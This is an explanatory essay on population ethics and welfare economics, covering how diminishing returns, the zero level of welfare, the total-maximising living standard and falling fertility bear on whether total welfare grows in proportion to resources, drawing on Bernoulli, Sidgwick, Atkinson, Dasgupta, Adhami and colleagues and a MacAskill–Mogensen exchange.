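# How population growth, copying and life extension make total welfare nearly linear in resources

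## Diminishing returns for one person and growth in the total

In welfare economics and population ethics, welfare means how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Food, shelter, medicine and free time raise welfare, and all of them use resources, which here means any energy, matter or consumption that can support lives. Economists have long assumed that extra resources help a person less the more that person already has. A first winter coat, for example, helps much more than a fifth. Each person's welfare can level off while total welfare keeps growing, because extra resources can also support additional people, who start with none. Under some conditions, the total grows almost in proportion to the resources available.

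### The curve for one person

The usual formula for diminishing returns goes back to a gambling puzzle in Bernoulli's *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), first published in Latin in 1738. A very poor man holds a lottery ticket with equal chances of paying nothing or 20,000 ducats. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thought the man would do well to sell it for 9,000. He explained this by proposing that the benefit of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so a ducat does half as much for someone with twice the wealth. He allowed for exceptions, such as a prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs exactly 2,000 more to buy his freedom, but thought them rare.

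Add up many small gains of this kind and the result is a logarithm. If c is what one person consumes in a year, that person's welfare for the year is

u(c) = ln(c/c0)

where ln is the natural logarithm and c0 is the zero level, the consumption at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Bernoulli's own formula has the same shape, but in place of c0 it has the wealth a person starts with, so its zero marks "no change" and has nothing to do with whether life is worth living.

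Suppose, purely for illustration, that the zero level is $1,000 a year.

| Consumption per year | Welfare | Cost of the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | – |
| $2,000 | 0.69 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | 1.39 | $2,000 |
| $8,000 | 2.08 | $4,000 |
| $16,000 | 2.77 | $8,000 |
| $32,000 | 3.47 | $16,000 |

Each doubling adds the same 0.69 and costs twice as much as the one before, so the curve is concave. It keeps rising, but very slowly. Giving one person ten times the welfare of the $16,000 life would take about $1.1 quadrillion a year.

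Under other plausible curves, a person's yearly welfare has a fixed ceiling. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) uses a family of curves in which one parameter sets how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls. Welfare has a ceiling when that parameter is above 1, which Hall and Jones considered likely. When it is 2, someone who consumes ten times the zero level already has 90% of the most welfare that consumption can give, and someone who consumes a hundred times the zero level has 99%. The logarithm has no ceiling, so it is a fairly generous assumption about how much one person can benefit from great wealth.

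### Why the zero level matters

The zero level, c0, makes no difference in most economic choices. Since ln(c/c0) equals ln(c) minus ln(c0), changing c0 only shifts the whole curve up or down by a constant. The constant cancels when a household decides how much to save or a government divides a budget among its citizens, because each compares different amounts of consumption for the same people.

A constant added to yearly welfare doesn't cancel when a choice affects how much life there is. Hall and Jones treat a person's lifetime welfare as yearly welfare multiplied by years lived. They credit Rosen (1988) with noticing that adding a constant to yearly welfare then makes an extra year more valuable compared with extra goods. People have more reason to pay for extra years when those years are very good than when they are barely better than nothing.

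Whether adding people raises total welfare also depends on the zero level. An income of $16,000 a year can support one person or be split evenly between two. With a zero level of $1,000, one person has a welfare of 2.77, while two people at $8,000 have 2.08 each, for a higher total of 4.16. With a zero level of $6,000, one person has 0.98, while two people have 0.29 each, for a lower total of about 0.58. The slope of the curve is the same in both cases, so an extra dollar does a person at $8,000 as much good in one as in the other. The total is higher with two people only if the zero level is below $4,000.

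So anyone comparing total welfare across populations of different sizes has to specify what level of welfare counts as zero. Greaves notes in *Population axiology*, a survey of rules for ranking such populations, that philosophers generally set zero at the point where a life becomes worth living. That definition doesn't specify how many dollars a year the point corresponds to.

One way to get a figure is to look at what people will pay to stay alive. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) starts from the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life, $7.4 million in 2006 prices. Such estimates are based on how much extra pay workers want for a slightly higher risk of death. A middle-aged American in 2006 had about 40 years left, which makes a year of life worth around $185,000, or 4.87 times the $38,000 that the average American consumed. On the logarithmic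 curve, that ratio equals u(c), so the average American was at 4.87 on the welfare scale, and the zero level comes out at roughly $290 of consumption a year.

I would be wrong to lean on such a number.

 

Adhami and colleagues also check their results with a value of life half as large and with one half as large again. The lower value implies a zero level of about $3,300 a year and the higher one about $26, so a threefold difference in the value of life changes the zero level more than a hundredfold. The method also extends the curve far below the incomes at which economists have observed trade-offs between money and safety. And it assumes, as Adhami and colleagues acknowledge, that the value of continuing to live is a guide to the value of coming into existence. This uncertainty about the zero level makes it hard to say how many good lives a given stock of resources could support, but it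 doesn't affect how quickly returns diminish for any one person.

### Fixed and free populations

A population that isn't fixed can be any size that the resources will support. In most everyday decisions the population is close enough to fixed, but there are clear exceptions. Greaves mentions the choice to have another child and the question of how much to spend on preventing climate change from reducing the number of people the Earth can sustain.

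In a fixed population, average and total welfare rise and fall together, because the total is the average times a constant number of people. If the number of people can change, one can rise while the other falls.

Growth in consumption per person can differ widely from growth in total welfare, as Japan and Mexico show. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, while Mexico's population tripled and Japan's grew by 30%. Adhami and colleagues measure total welfare as the number of people times u(c), and convert its growth into the growth in consumption that would have been worth as much. On that measure, Mexico rises from the 36th percentile of countries to the 88th, and Japan falls to the 32nd. Across their 101 countries, growth averages 6.2% a year by the total measure and 2.1% for consumption per person, and population accounts for about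 two thirds of the larger figure. They argue that the choice of measure greatly affects the results, without claiming that the total is the right one to use.

Population has such a large effect in these results because consumption has diminishing returns. At the American consumption level of 2006, 1% more people adds as much to total welfare as 4.87% more consumption for everyone. As people get richer, another dollar does less for each of them, and an additional life at their standard of living becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption.

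Because of these diminishing returns, a tiny share of vast resources is enough to give a fixed group of humans most of the welfare open to them. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) rely on this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* when they suggest a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of all resources and gives the rest to digital minds (minds that run on computer hardware).

### Does it matter whether value is linear?

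In March 2025, the Oxford philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Will MacAskill disagreed about what this implies in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). The symposium was a written discussion of whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which intelligent life survives. It took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people interested in how to do the most good.

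One participant had suggested that the answer depends partly on whether value is linear in resources, meaning that doubling the resources doubles the greatest value anyone can achieve with them. MacAskill explained that if value is linear, a civilisation can avoid extinction and flourish but still miss most of the value it could have achieved, because it uses only a small part of the resources within reach or uses them inefficiently. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example of an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way when about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On the linear view, that society would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. If value isn't linear, a merely good future may be close to the best one.

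Mogensen wasn't sure that linearity was useful to think about. He wrote that for a fixed population, the value of the outcome is presumably a strictly concave function of resources. Doubling the population might double the value, but it wasn't clear to him that this counts as doubling the resources. He also asked why concavity should matter. He suggested that the important question is whether some achievable futures are many orders of magnitude better than the present, which can be true even if value eventually levels off, provided it levels off high enough.

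In reply to the point about population, MacAskill said that twice as many people would need twice the resources. By the figures in the table above, a thousand people who each consume $16,000 have a total welfare of about 2,770. If the resources double and the same thousand people share them, the total rises by a quarter, to about 3,470, so Mogensen is right about a fixed population. If the extra resources instead support a second thousand people at $16,000 each, total welfare doubles, so MacAskill is right when the population grows with the resources.

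MacAskill's reply has a gap, though. Twice as many people need twice the resources, but a society that doubles its resources may spend them on something other than supporting more people. Linearity is a claim about the most welfare that resources could produce.

MacAskill's other reply applies even when nobody new comes into existence. He agreed that value is concave for a fixed population "given current levels of technology", but thought this might change with technology such as indefinite life extension, at least if a person's welfare is proportional to the number of happy years lived. For example, someone who consumes $16,000 a year for 80 years would have a lifetime welfare of about 222. Doubling yearly consumption would raise that to 277. Doubling the length of the life at the same yearly consumption would use the same total resources but raise welfare to 444, twice the original figure,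 because diminishing returns apply within each year and the extra money pays for more years.

This depends heavily on the assumption that each further happy year adds as much as the one before. Hall and Jones assume the same in their simplest model, but they also consider a version in which a longer life has diminishing returns.

In explaining why concavity should matter, MacAskill accepted that value could in principle level off somewhere very high, but he doubted that people who believe in a ceiling have that in mind. He thought their belief came from common-sense intuitions, which would put the ceiling so low by cosmic standards that an excellent civilisation confined to the solar system would already be more than halfway to it. He wasn't defending linearity as the truth about ethics. Elsewhere in the symposium he said that he had no positive view he was excited about, and in Forethought's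 *The Saturation View* (2026) he later proposed a theory on which very similar lives add less and less value as their number grows.

Extra resources might get around the limits of a single person's yearly welfare by supporting more people, running more copies of digital minds, or giving existing minds more years of life. Each of these depends on different facts about biology, technology and what people choose to do. Even if one of them works, two questions remain. One is which views of population ethics imply that a larger total makes the world better. The other is whether satisfying humans would still take so few resources, compared with what everyone else could gain, once humans share resources with digital minds.

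## Why the greatest possible total is proportional to resources

Suppose resources are the only limit on the number of people. The greatest total welfare then depends on how many people share a given stock. The best number lies between a small population, whose members are rich and get little from their last dollars, and a very large one, whose members live close to the zero level and add almost nothing to the total. For most concave welfare curves with a positive zero level, doubling the resources doubles both the best number of people and the total welfare.

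### Choosing the number of people

Let N people share resources R equally, so that each consumes c = R/N. Equal shares are best if everyone has the same concave welfare curve, because a dollar then does more good to a poorer person than to a richer one. Total welfare is

W = N u(R/N)

Since N = R/c, the total also equals

W = R × u(c)/c

In this second form R is just a multiplier. The other factor, u(c)/c, is the welfare that each unit of resources produces when every person consumes c, and it doesn't depend on the size of the stock. So the consumption level that makes u(c)/c as high as possible is the best one for a small stock and for an enormous one. Call it c*, the total-maximising consumption. The best population is R/c*, and the greatest total is

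W* = R × u(c*)/c*

The fraction u(c*)/c* is the welfare yield, the most welfare obtainable per unit of resources. It is a constant, so doubling R doubles W*.

To find c*, think about adding one person to a population that already uses the whole stock. The newcomer's life adds u(c) to the total. But the newcomer also consumes c, and everyone else has to give up a little to provide it. Each unit they give up costs them u'(c), the slope of the welfare curve at their level of consumption, so together they lose c × u'(c). Adding people raises the total as long as u(c) is larger than c × u'(c). The population has reached its best size when the two are equal, which means that

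u'(c*) = u(c*)/c*

The table below works this out for $16 million a year, on the logarithmic curve with a zero level of $1,000.

| People | Consumption each | Welfare each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $32,000 | 3.47 | 1,733 |
| 1,000 | $16,000 | 2.77 | 2,773 |
| 2,000 | $8,000 | 2.08 | 4,159 |
| 4,000 | $4,000 | 1.39 | 5,545 |
| 5,886 | $2,718 | 1.00 | 5,886 |
| 8,000 | $2,000 | 0.69 | 5,545 |
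| 16,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The total is greatest with 5,886 people. Any number from 4,000 to 8,000 gives at least 94% of that maximum, but the total falls to zero when 16,000 people live at the zero level. With $32 million a year, every figure in the first and last columns would double and the two middle columns would stay the same.

A graph of welfare against consumption also shows c*. A straight line from the origin to a point on the curve has slope u(c)/c. The line is flat at the zero level, where the curve crosses the horizontal axis. As the point moves right, the line gets steeper until it is tangent to the curve, then becomes less steep. Consumption at the tangent point is c*, which doesn't depend on the size of the stock. Atkinson (2012), in *Optimum population, welfare economics, and inequality*, uses this diagram to consider whether the planet is full. With a fixed stock, a larger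 population means a point further left, and he shades everything to the left of the tangent point as "full".

### A millionfold increase in resources

On the logarithmic curve the slope at c is 1/c, so c × u'(c) always equals 1. An extra person's share costs everyone else a combined 1 unit of welfare, however rich or poor they are. It is worth adding people until each has a welfare of exactly 1, which happens when ln(c/c0) = 1. That gives

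c* = e c0

where e is about 2.718. The best population is R/(e c0), and because each person's welfare is 1, the greatest total is also R/(e c0). Atkinson takes the international poverty line of the time, $1.25 a day, as the zero level and gets a c* of $3.40 a day.

Ten billion people who each consume c* have a total welfare of ten billion. If their resources increase a millionfold and the population stays the same, each person consumes a million times as much and has a welfare of 1 + ln(1,000,000), or about 14.8, so total welfare is about 14.8 times what it was. If the population instead grows a millionfold at the old standard of living, total welfare is a million times what it was, which is about 67,500 times as much as the same resources produce in the first case.

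A real population would probably do something in between, and use some of the extra resources to support more people and the rest to make everyone richer. One simple way to describe this is to let N grow as R to the power a, where a = 0 is a fixed population and a = 1 is one that keeps pace with resources. When resources grow by a factor k, the total then grows by a factor of

k^a × [1 + (1 − a) ln k]

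| a | Growth in population | Growth in consumption each | Growth in total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1,000,000 times | 14.8 times |
| 0.5 | 1,000 times | 1,000 times | about 7,900 times |
| 0.9 | about 251,000 times | about 4 times | about 598,000 times |
| 1 | 1,000,000 times | none | 1,000,000 times |

With a = 0.9, everyone becomes four times as rich and total welfare reaches 60% of what strict proportionality would give. In this sense, total welfare can be "nearly linear" in resources. But the shortfall grows with the size of the increase. If resources grew a trillionfold, the same population rule would give only about 24% of the proportional figure.

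If a society starts at c*, it hardly matters whether it uses a small increase in resources to support new people or gives it to existing ones, because c* is defined as the point where the two uses are equally good. An extra 1% raises the total by 1% if it supports new people and by 0.995% if it goes to existing ones. The difference is important for large increases, since doubling the resources raises the total by 100% in the first case and by 69% in the second. If people are already well above c*, the difference is important even for small increases. At $16,000 each in the example above, an extra 1% of resources raises the total by 1% if it supports new people at the same standard of living, but by only 0.36% if existing people share it.

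### When each person's welfare has a ceiling

The logarithm has no upper limit, and one might suspect that the result depends on this. It doesn't. Take the curve

u(c) = b − 1/c

which belongs to the family that Hall and Jones use and has a ceiling of b. Its zero level is 1/b. The slope at c is 1/c², so c × u'(c) equals 1/c, and the condition for the best population becomes b − 1/c = 1/c. The solution is c* = 2/b, twice the zero level. Each person has a welfare of b/2, the stock supports R × b/2 people, and the greatest total is R × b²/4, which is again proportional to R.

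A population that starts at c* on this curve is already halfway to its ceiling. If its size is fixed, a millionfold increase in resources less than doubles its total welfare, whereas the total still grows a millionfold if the population is free to grow. A ceiling on how well one life can go therefore makes it even more wasteful to use a large stock of resources on a fixed group. Only a ceiling on the value of the whole outcome, which is a very different claim, would stop the total from growing.

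The more sharply a curve flattens, the closer c* comes to the zero level. Dasgupta's *Birth and Death* notes that the best living standard falls as aversion to risk and inequality grows, and approaches the zero level in the limit. Maskin's *Commentary on Partha Dasgupta's Birth and Death* explains why. When the curve is highly concave, raising people's consumption more than a little above the zero level does little for them but greatly reduces the number of people the stock can support. Maskin describes lives at c* as good, "but barely".

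That description depends on whether we measure a life by its consumption or its welfare. Atkinson gives a more general curve that Dasgupta has used, u(c) = b − c^(−σ), where a larger σ means that the curve flattens sooner. For σ = 4, c* is only 1.5 times the zero level, but a person who consumes that much has 80% of the upper limit on welfare.

### Why there has to be a positive zero level

Both curves so far reach zero welfare while consumption is still positive. If a curve doesn't, there may be no best population. Suppose u(c) = √c, so even the poorest life is slightly good. The total is then N × √(R/N), or √(NR), which rises without limit as N grows. A hundred units of resources produce a total of 10 if one person has them all, 100 if a hundred people share them, and 1,000 if ten thousand people do. On the diagram, the curve starts at the origin and the straight line keeps getting steeper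 as consumption falls, so it never becomes a tangent. Because no stock of resources has a greatest total, it is meaningless to talk about doubling that total.

Atkinson uses this curve to find a hidden assumption in arguments for Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. One version, which Atkinson takes from Mulgan, repeatedly doubles the population while leaving each person more than half as happy as before. With a fixed stock of resources and the square-root curve, this is always possible, because a person whose consumption is halved keeps 71% of their welfare. If welfare reaches zero at a positive level of consumption, it eventually becomes impossible, because halving consumption again would reduce each person's welfare to zero or below.

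Even a tiny positive zero level restores a best population size. With u(c) = √c − √c0, for example, c* is four times c0. But the yield depends heavily on the zero level. In the logarithmic case the yield is 1/(e c0), so halving the zero level doubles the welfare from the same stock. The range of zero levels implied by Adhami and colleagues' figures therefore leaves the yield uncertain by a factor of more than a hundred, although doubling the resources doubles the total at either end of that range.

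### How the condition developed

The idea behind the condition predates the mathematics. In *Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick objected to economists of the school of Malthus who assumed that the best population is the one with the highest average happiness. He argued that if the aim is total happiness, we must weigh the gain to the extra people against the loss to everyone else. Population should then grow until the product of "multiplying the number of persons living into the amount of average happiness" is greatest. That product is N × u(c), and weighing the gain against the loss means comparing u(c) with c × u'(c). Sidgwick assumed that the average life contains more pleasure than pain, and he gave no formula for how happiness depends on resources.

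John Q (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, does not regard this as progress. He points out that the early utilitarians, from Bentham to Mill, supported limiting population. He argues that they cared about existing people and the children who would actually be born, and gave no weight to hypothetical extra people who might raise the total. He thinks Sidgwick asserted the rule without really arguing for it. Sidgwick did briefly give a reason, which is that happiness on the whole is what utilitarians say they want. John Q's objection is to maximising the total, so it does not affect the calculation of what maximises it.

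People also produce things, and the derivation above ignores this. James Meade took production into account in a chapter of *Trade and Welfare* (1955). An extra person costs others only what that person consumes minus what they add to output, so the condition becomes

u(c*) = u'(c*) × (c* − m)

where m is the extra person's contribution to output. Dasgupta later named this the Sidgwick–Meade rule. On the logarithmic curve with a zero level of $1,000, suppose that an extra person adds half as much to output as they consume. The best level of welfare falls from 1 to 0.5, and c* falls from $2,718 to $1,649. Newcomers pay part of their own way, so it is worth having more of them. Atkinson adds that if machines come to do most conventional work, extra people will contribute less and the best population will be smaller.

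The greatest possible total welfare can be proportional to natural resources even when output also depends on the number of people. In a model from *Birth and Death* that Maskin describes, production has constant returns to scale, so doubling both natural resources and people doubles output. Consumption per person then stays the same and total welfare doubles. The best ratio of people to natural resources is therefore the same for any amount of natural resources.

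Dasgupta first wrote about the subject in "On the Concept of Optimum Population" (1969). The problem of choosing a population as an outside observer would, before anyone exists, is now known by his name for it, the Genesis Problem. He doesn't think actual generations are in that position. In *Population, consumption and resources* (1997), he developed an ethics in which each generation's reasons depend on its place in time, and found that it can prescribe a considerably smaller population than classical utilitarianism does.

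Nakano and Nishimura (2025), in *Optimal longevity of a dynasty*, state the condition in the same form as above and apply it to people who live one after another. In one case, each generation is one person, who inherits what remains of an original 150 units. The stock neither grows nor decays. If welfare is logarithmic in consumption and reaches zero at one unit, the best plan is for about 55 generations to consume 2.7 units each. With 300 units, there would be about 110 generations at the same standard of living. But if the stock grows when people invest it, and later generations count as much as earlier ones, the total in this version of the model has no upper limit. The proportional result therefore applies to a stock that people cannot enlarge by investing.

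All of this work starts from a rule about welfare and derives the best population. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), in *Rationalizable Solutions to Pure Population Problems*, instead started with conditions on the best population and derived the rule. They required the best population to be proportional to the stock of resources, which they considered reasonable because the stock represents the environment's carrying capacity. They also assumed that nothing is wasted, that the best population isn't always zero, and that if having no people is a best choice for one stock, it is the only best choice for any smaller stock. They proved that under these and some technical conditions, the choices must match those of a rule that adds up each person's welfare (possibly rescaled) minus some fixed level. The total view is the case where that level is zero. Average utilitarianism fails the proportionality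 requirement because it always recommends a population of one.

The theorem is about which population to choose and doesn't determine how much better one outcome is than another. Someone who thinks an outcome's value is the square root of total welfare would choose the same populations as someone who thinks it is the total itself. But on the square-root view, four times the resources would produce only twice the value.

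### Small, rich populations

A utilitarian does not have to favour huge populations, though critics often assume so, because the condition does not require c* to be low. Atkinson shows that any population, however small, is the best one for some concave curve. He picks a point on the diagram to be the optimum and draws a line to it from the origin. He then builds a curve from two straight pieces that meet at that point, the first steeper than the line and the second less steep.

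For example, suppose that every dollar between $1,000 and $50,000 a year does a person the same amount of good and that further dollars do almost none. Welfare per dollar then rises until income reaches $50,000, so $16 million a year should go to 320 people. This requires the strong assumption that a person with $49,000 gains as much from another dollar as a person with $2,000, whereas Bernoulli's rule implies that the richer person gains about 4% as much.

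Another way to get a rich population is to raise the zero level. With c0 at $20,000, the logarithmic curve gives a c* of about $54,000. But this would imply that the average person in 2012 had welfare well below zero, since average world consumption, by Atkinson's figures, was a little over seven times $3.40 a day, or roughly $9,000 a year.

Maskin questions whether the curve is concave. Economists usually justify the concave shape by citing people's dislike of risk or society's dislike of inequality. He replies that attitudes to risk may not reflect how well a life goes, and that the dislike of inequality is about how to combine different people's welfare. He accepts that the curve may be concave for other reasons. If there were no diminishing returns, with u(c) = c − c0, the best population would be one person who consumes everything. The total would be R − c0, which is also almost exactly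 proportional to resources when R is large.

One way to express ethical concern about inequality is to give extra weight to the welfare of the worse off, by applying a concave function to each person's welfare before adding it up. Atkinson reports Dasgupta's finding that, when everyone is identical, this favours a larger population, a result Dasgupta said he still found puzzling.

Actual inequality can have the opposite effect. Suppose half the population always consumes three times as much as the other half. On the logarithmic curve with a zero level of $1,000, the best average consumption rises from $2,718 to about $3,140, and both the best population and the greatest total fall by 13%. The greatest total is still proportional to resources, as long as the inequality doesn't change as the population grows. Atkinson warns that the direction of the effect depends on the curve, and that a quadratic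 curve gives the opposite result.

### Why proportionality is only approximate

People come in whole numbers, so the best population can't always match the formula. Blackorby and colleagues note that proportionality therefore holds only approximately. With a zero level of $1,000 and a stock of $4,000 a year, the formula gives an optimum of about 1.5 people. One person and two people give the same total, 6% below the theoretical maximum. For populations in the billions, the error is negligible.

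Shared needs make a larger difference. A society may need some things, such as an asteroid defence, that take the same amount of resources for any number of people. If they use up a tenth of the original stock, doubling the stock leaves 2.1 times as much for everything else, and total welfare grows slightly faster than resources. The effect fades as the stock gets larger. Information goods have a similar effect, because a song or a vaccine design takes no more resources to create when more people use it. Ord (2014) argues in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that population ethics often neglects such benefits and concentrates on the downsides of growth.

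A larger population may also be more productive per person. Maskin expects specialisation to produce increasing returns until natural resources become scarce. Eden and Kuruc (2023), in *Marginal Benefits of Population*, model an economy in which additional people produce new ideas but reduce each person's share of fixed natural resources. In their calibrated model, a larger stable population has higher income per person. If natural resources grew along with the population, each person's share would not shrink, so the benefit from ideas would make total welfare grow more than proportionally. The evidence is mixed. Atkinson cites a review in which Young called the findings on scale effects "inconsistent", and he points out that inventors who build on one another's work can all follow the same dead end.

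Crowding works against proportionality when something important, such as the atmosphere or the area of a single planet, stays fixed while other resources grow. If the extra resources include more room, crowding need not increase, since twice as many people on twice as much land are no more crowded than before. Atkinson adds that extra people may also need new infrastructure and use up resources that can't be replaced.

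If every doubling of the population made each person's consumption worth about 7% less to them, the greatest total on the logarithmic curve would grow as R to the power 0.91. A millionfold increase in resources would then multiply the greatest total by about 285,000.

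## Whether more resources become more people

The greatest possible total welfare is what a stock of resources could produce if someone chose the number of people to maximise welfare. In practice, couples decide how many children to have, for their own reasons. Whether actual total welfare grows in proportion to resources therefore depends on how much of any increase supports additional people and how much makes existing people richer.

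Over the last five centuries, growth in total consumption has been split roughly evenly between more people and more consumption per person. Adhami and colleagues use estimates that world consumption per person rose 20-fold from 1500 to 2018 and total consumption rose 316-fold, which means the population grew about 16-fold. If population grows as resources to the power a, as in the earlier example, these figures give an a of about 0.48. More recently, population growth has made up a smaller share. From 1960 to 2019, population grew by an average of 1.6% a year and consumption per person by 2.8%, weighting countries by population, which gives an a of about 0.36. In Japan in the 2010s, total consumption rose slightly while the population fell, so a was negative.

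These numbers show how growth was divided, but not what caused it. People produce most of what they consume, so population growth was partly a cause of the rise in consumption as well as a result of it.

### What population growth is worth

Adhami and colleagues needed a way to add growth in population to growth in living standards. When total welfare is N × u(c), 1% more people raise it by 1%. Raising everyone's consumption by 1% does less, because of diminishing returns. It raises total welfare by u'(c) × c/u(c) per cent. The inverse of that fraction,

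v(c) = u(c) / (u'(c) × c)

is the number of percentage points of consumption growth that are worth as much as one point of population growth. It is also the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Growth in total welfare, expressed as the growth in consumption that would have been worth as much, is then

v(c) × gN + gc

where gN is population growth and gc is growth in consumption per person.

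The estimate of v for the United States in 2006, 4.87, came from the pay workers accept for riskier jobs. Adhami and colleagues have no comparable estimates for most other places and years, so they extrapolate with the logarithmic curve, on which v equals u(c) and rises as people get richer. On this curve, v for the United States is slightly below 2 in 1820 and about 5 in 2019. Across their 101 countries from 1960 to 2019, v averages 2.7.

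The formula explains why Mexico overtakes Japan. Consumption per person grew by 1.8% a year in Mexico and 3.2% in Japan, but population growth adds 6.8 points in Mexico, for a total of 8.6%, and only 1.7 points in Japan, for a total of 4.9%. In the 2010s, Japan's total welfare fell by the equivalent of 0.3% of consumption a year, although the average Japanese person got slightly richer.

Most of the extra life came from extra people, at least in the 24 countries where Adhami and colleagues could separate births from longer lives. If death rates at each age had stayed constant, the population of these countries would have grown by 0.53% a year instead of 0.72%. In Italy and Japan, however, longer lives account for about three quarters of population growth.

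Several robustness checks change the results little. Allowing for inequality within countries lowers average growth from 6.1% to 6.0% a year in a sample covering 1980 to 2007. Crediting migrants to the country they came from makes a large difference for places such as Ireland and Hong Kong, but the adjusted and original figures still have a correlation of 0.92.

A more demanding check uses surveys of how people spend their time in six countries. It also counts the welfare parents get from leisure, from having children and from their children's prospects. These additions lower estimated growth in total welfare from 5.4% to 4.7% a year in the United States, and from 6.5% to 3.4% in Mexico, where people had less leisure and fewer children. Part of the reduction comes from counting children's consumption twice, once for the children and once for the parents who care about it, which makes consumption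 growth more valuable relative to population growth.

The calculation by Adhami and colleagues covers people who actually lived between 1960 and 2019, and doesn't require the total view to hold for arbitrarily large populations. They leave out how people affect production, pollution and the supply of ideas, so they say they cannot judge whether fertility is too low or whether the historical fall in birth rates was good or bad.

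### How far people are above c*

The same ratio, v, shows whether a population's consumption is above or below c*, the level that maximises total welfare. At c*, u(c) equals c × u'(c), so v is 1. If v is above 1, consumption is above c*. By this measure, most countries are well above c*. Ethiopia is an exception for much of the period, with an average v of 0.7.

On the baseline curve, measuring consumption in units of the American average for 2006, welfare is

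u(c) = 4.87 + ln c

Setting this equal to 1 gives a c* of about $790 a year in 2006 dollars, 2.7 times the zero level of about $290 found earlier. This c* is about $2.20 a day, somewhat below the $3.40 Atkinson got by starting from the poverty line.

Their curve implies that the $38,000 consumed by one average American could support 48 people at c*, with almost ten times the total welfare, though they do not make this calculation themselves. But the only measured point on the curve is $38,000, which is 48 times c*. The calculation also holds total consumption fixed, as though the other 47 people produced nothing and needed no extra houses or roads.

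The estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The middle column below gives c* for each of six curves that Adhami and colleagues try. The last column gives the growth in total welfare they report for 1960 to 2019. These figures weight countries by population, so the baseline is 5.9% rather than the 6.2% given earlier.

| Curve | c* (2006 dollars) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm (baseline) | $790 | 5.9% |
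| Returns diminish faster as people get richer | about $2,200 | 4.5% |
| Value of life half as large, with a similar adjustment | about $2,000 | 4.4% |
| Returns diminish more slowly than on the logarithm | none | 15.8% |
| v is 4.87 everywhere | none | 10.6% |
| v is 2.7 everywhere | none | 7.1% |

In the last three rows, v is above 1 at every level of consumption. These curves have no positive zero level, so, as with the square-root curve, a fixed stock has no best population. They still deserve attention because evidence on how the value of life varies with income is mixed, and Adhami and colleagues cite Weil's argument that a constant v is a reasonable reading of it. But people need some minimum consumption to survive, so if v is above 1 all the way down to subsistence, the best population is the largest one that can stay alive.

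Curves that flatten sharply cause the opposite problem. With the same American value of life and the curve u(c) = 5.87 − 1/c, c* is about $12,900 and the zero level is about $6,500, so life would have had negative value in 84 of the 101 countries in 1960. Adhami and colleagues reject this because estimates from poor countries indicate that people there value staying alive. The second and third rows of the table avoid the problem by making returns diminish more slowly at low incomes and setting the zero level, again by assumption, at the lowest consumption in the data, about $370 a year in Zimbabwe in 1995.

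The evidence is good enough to say that Americans live far above c* on any of these curves, but it is a much weaker guide to the value of c*. Living above c* means that dividing the same resources among more people would raise total welfare, which has very little to do with why people have children.

### Fertility has fallen as incomes have risen

According to Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), for most of history people wanted more children than they could feed. When the economy grew, the population grew until average incomes were close to subsistence again. Industrialisation ended this pattern. Modern economies could feed many more people than they do, but the global average number of births per woman fell from over five in 1965 to around 2.3. In 2022 it was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in Brazil and 1.1 in South Korea. Without migration, a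 population eventually shrinks if births per woman stay below about 2.1.

The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024*, the latest edition, puts the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. The UN expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think population decline will start much sooner. They estimate that world fertility probably fell below the replacement level in 2026, and they project that population will peak in 2056. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, notes that this is three decades before the UN's projected peak. The Chinese news outlet Red Star News (红星新闻), in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), reports that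 the projected peak is 9 billion people and that fertility is still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of levelling off in any of them.

Poorer countries account for much of the recent fall in fertility, so great wealth isn't its only cause. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, Fernández-Villaverde (2026) attributes the fall to modern life, which makes it easy to have no children and harder to have a third. He and Norrick think the very rich countries may eventually have the highest fertility in the world, but still below replacement. So even if fertility started to rise with income, the number of people could keep falling.

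Thorstad uses trends like these to criticise estimates of how many people the future could contain. Such estimates usually multiply the number of people a region can support by how long it stays habitable. For Earth alone, MacAskill's assumptions give 50 million billion future lives. Thorstad contrasts this with a projection by the demographers Geruso and Spears, in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. The first figure is more than a million times the second, and the gap does not come from a disagreement about how many people Earth could feed.

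A projection that extends one fertility rate over many centuries deserves little confidence, and Thorstad accepts that the standard models could be wrong. But the assumption that people will fill whatever space they have calls for the same caution, because it is also a prediction about how people will behave.

### Two models of how births respond to resources

In the Malthusian model, fertility rises with income, and births balance deaths at some level of consumption. More resources raise incomes for a while, so the population grows until consumption returns to that level. Doubling the resources eventually doubles the population, so total welfare is proportional to resources even if no one tries to maximise it.

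But the level at which births balance deaths need not be near c*. On the logarithmic curve with a zero level of $1,000, c* is $2,718. If the population settles at $1,500 each, the same resources produce only about 73% of the greatest possible total. If it settles at $800, people's lives are worse than nothing for them, and doubling the resources doubles a negative total. A return to Malthusian growth could therefore be a disaster even if it made total welfare linear in resources.

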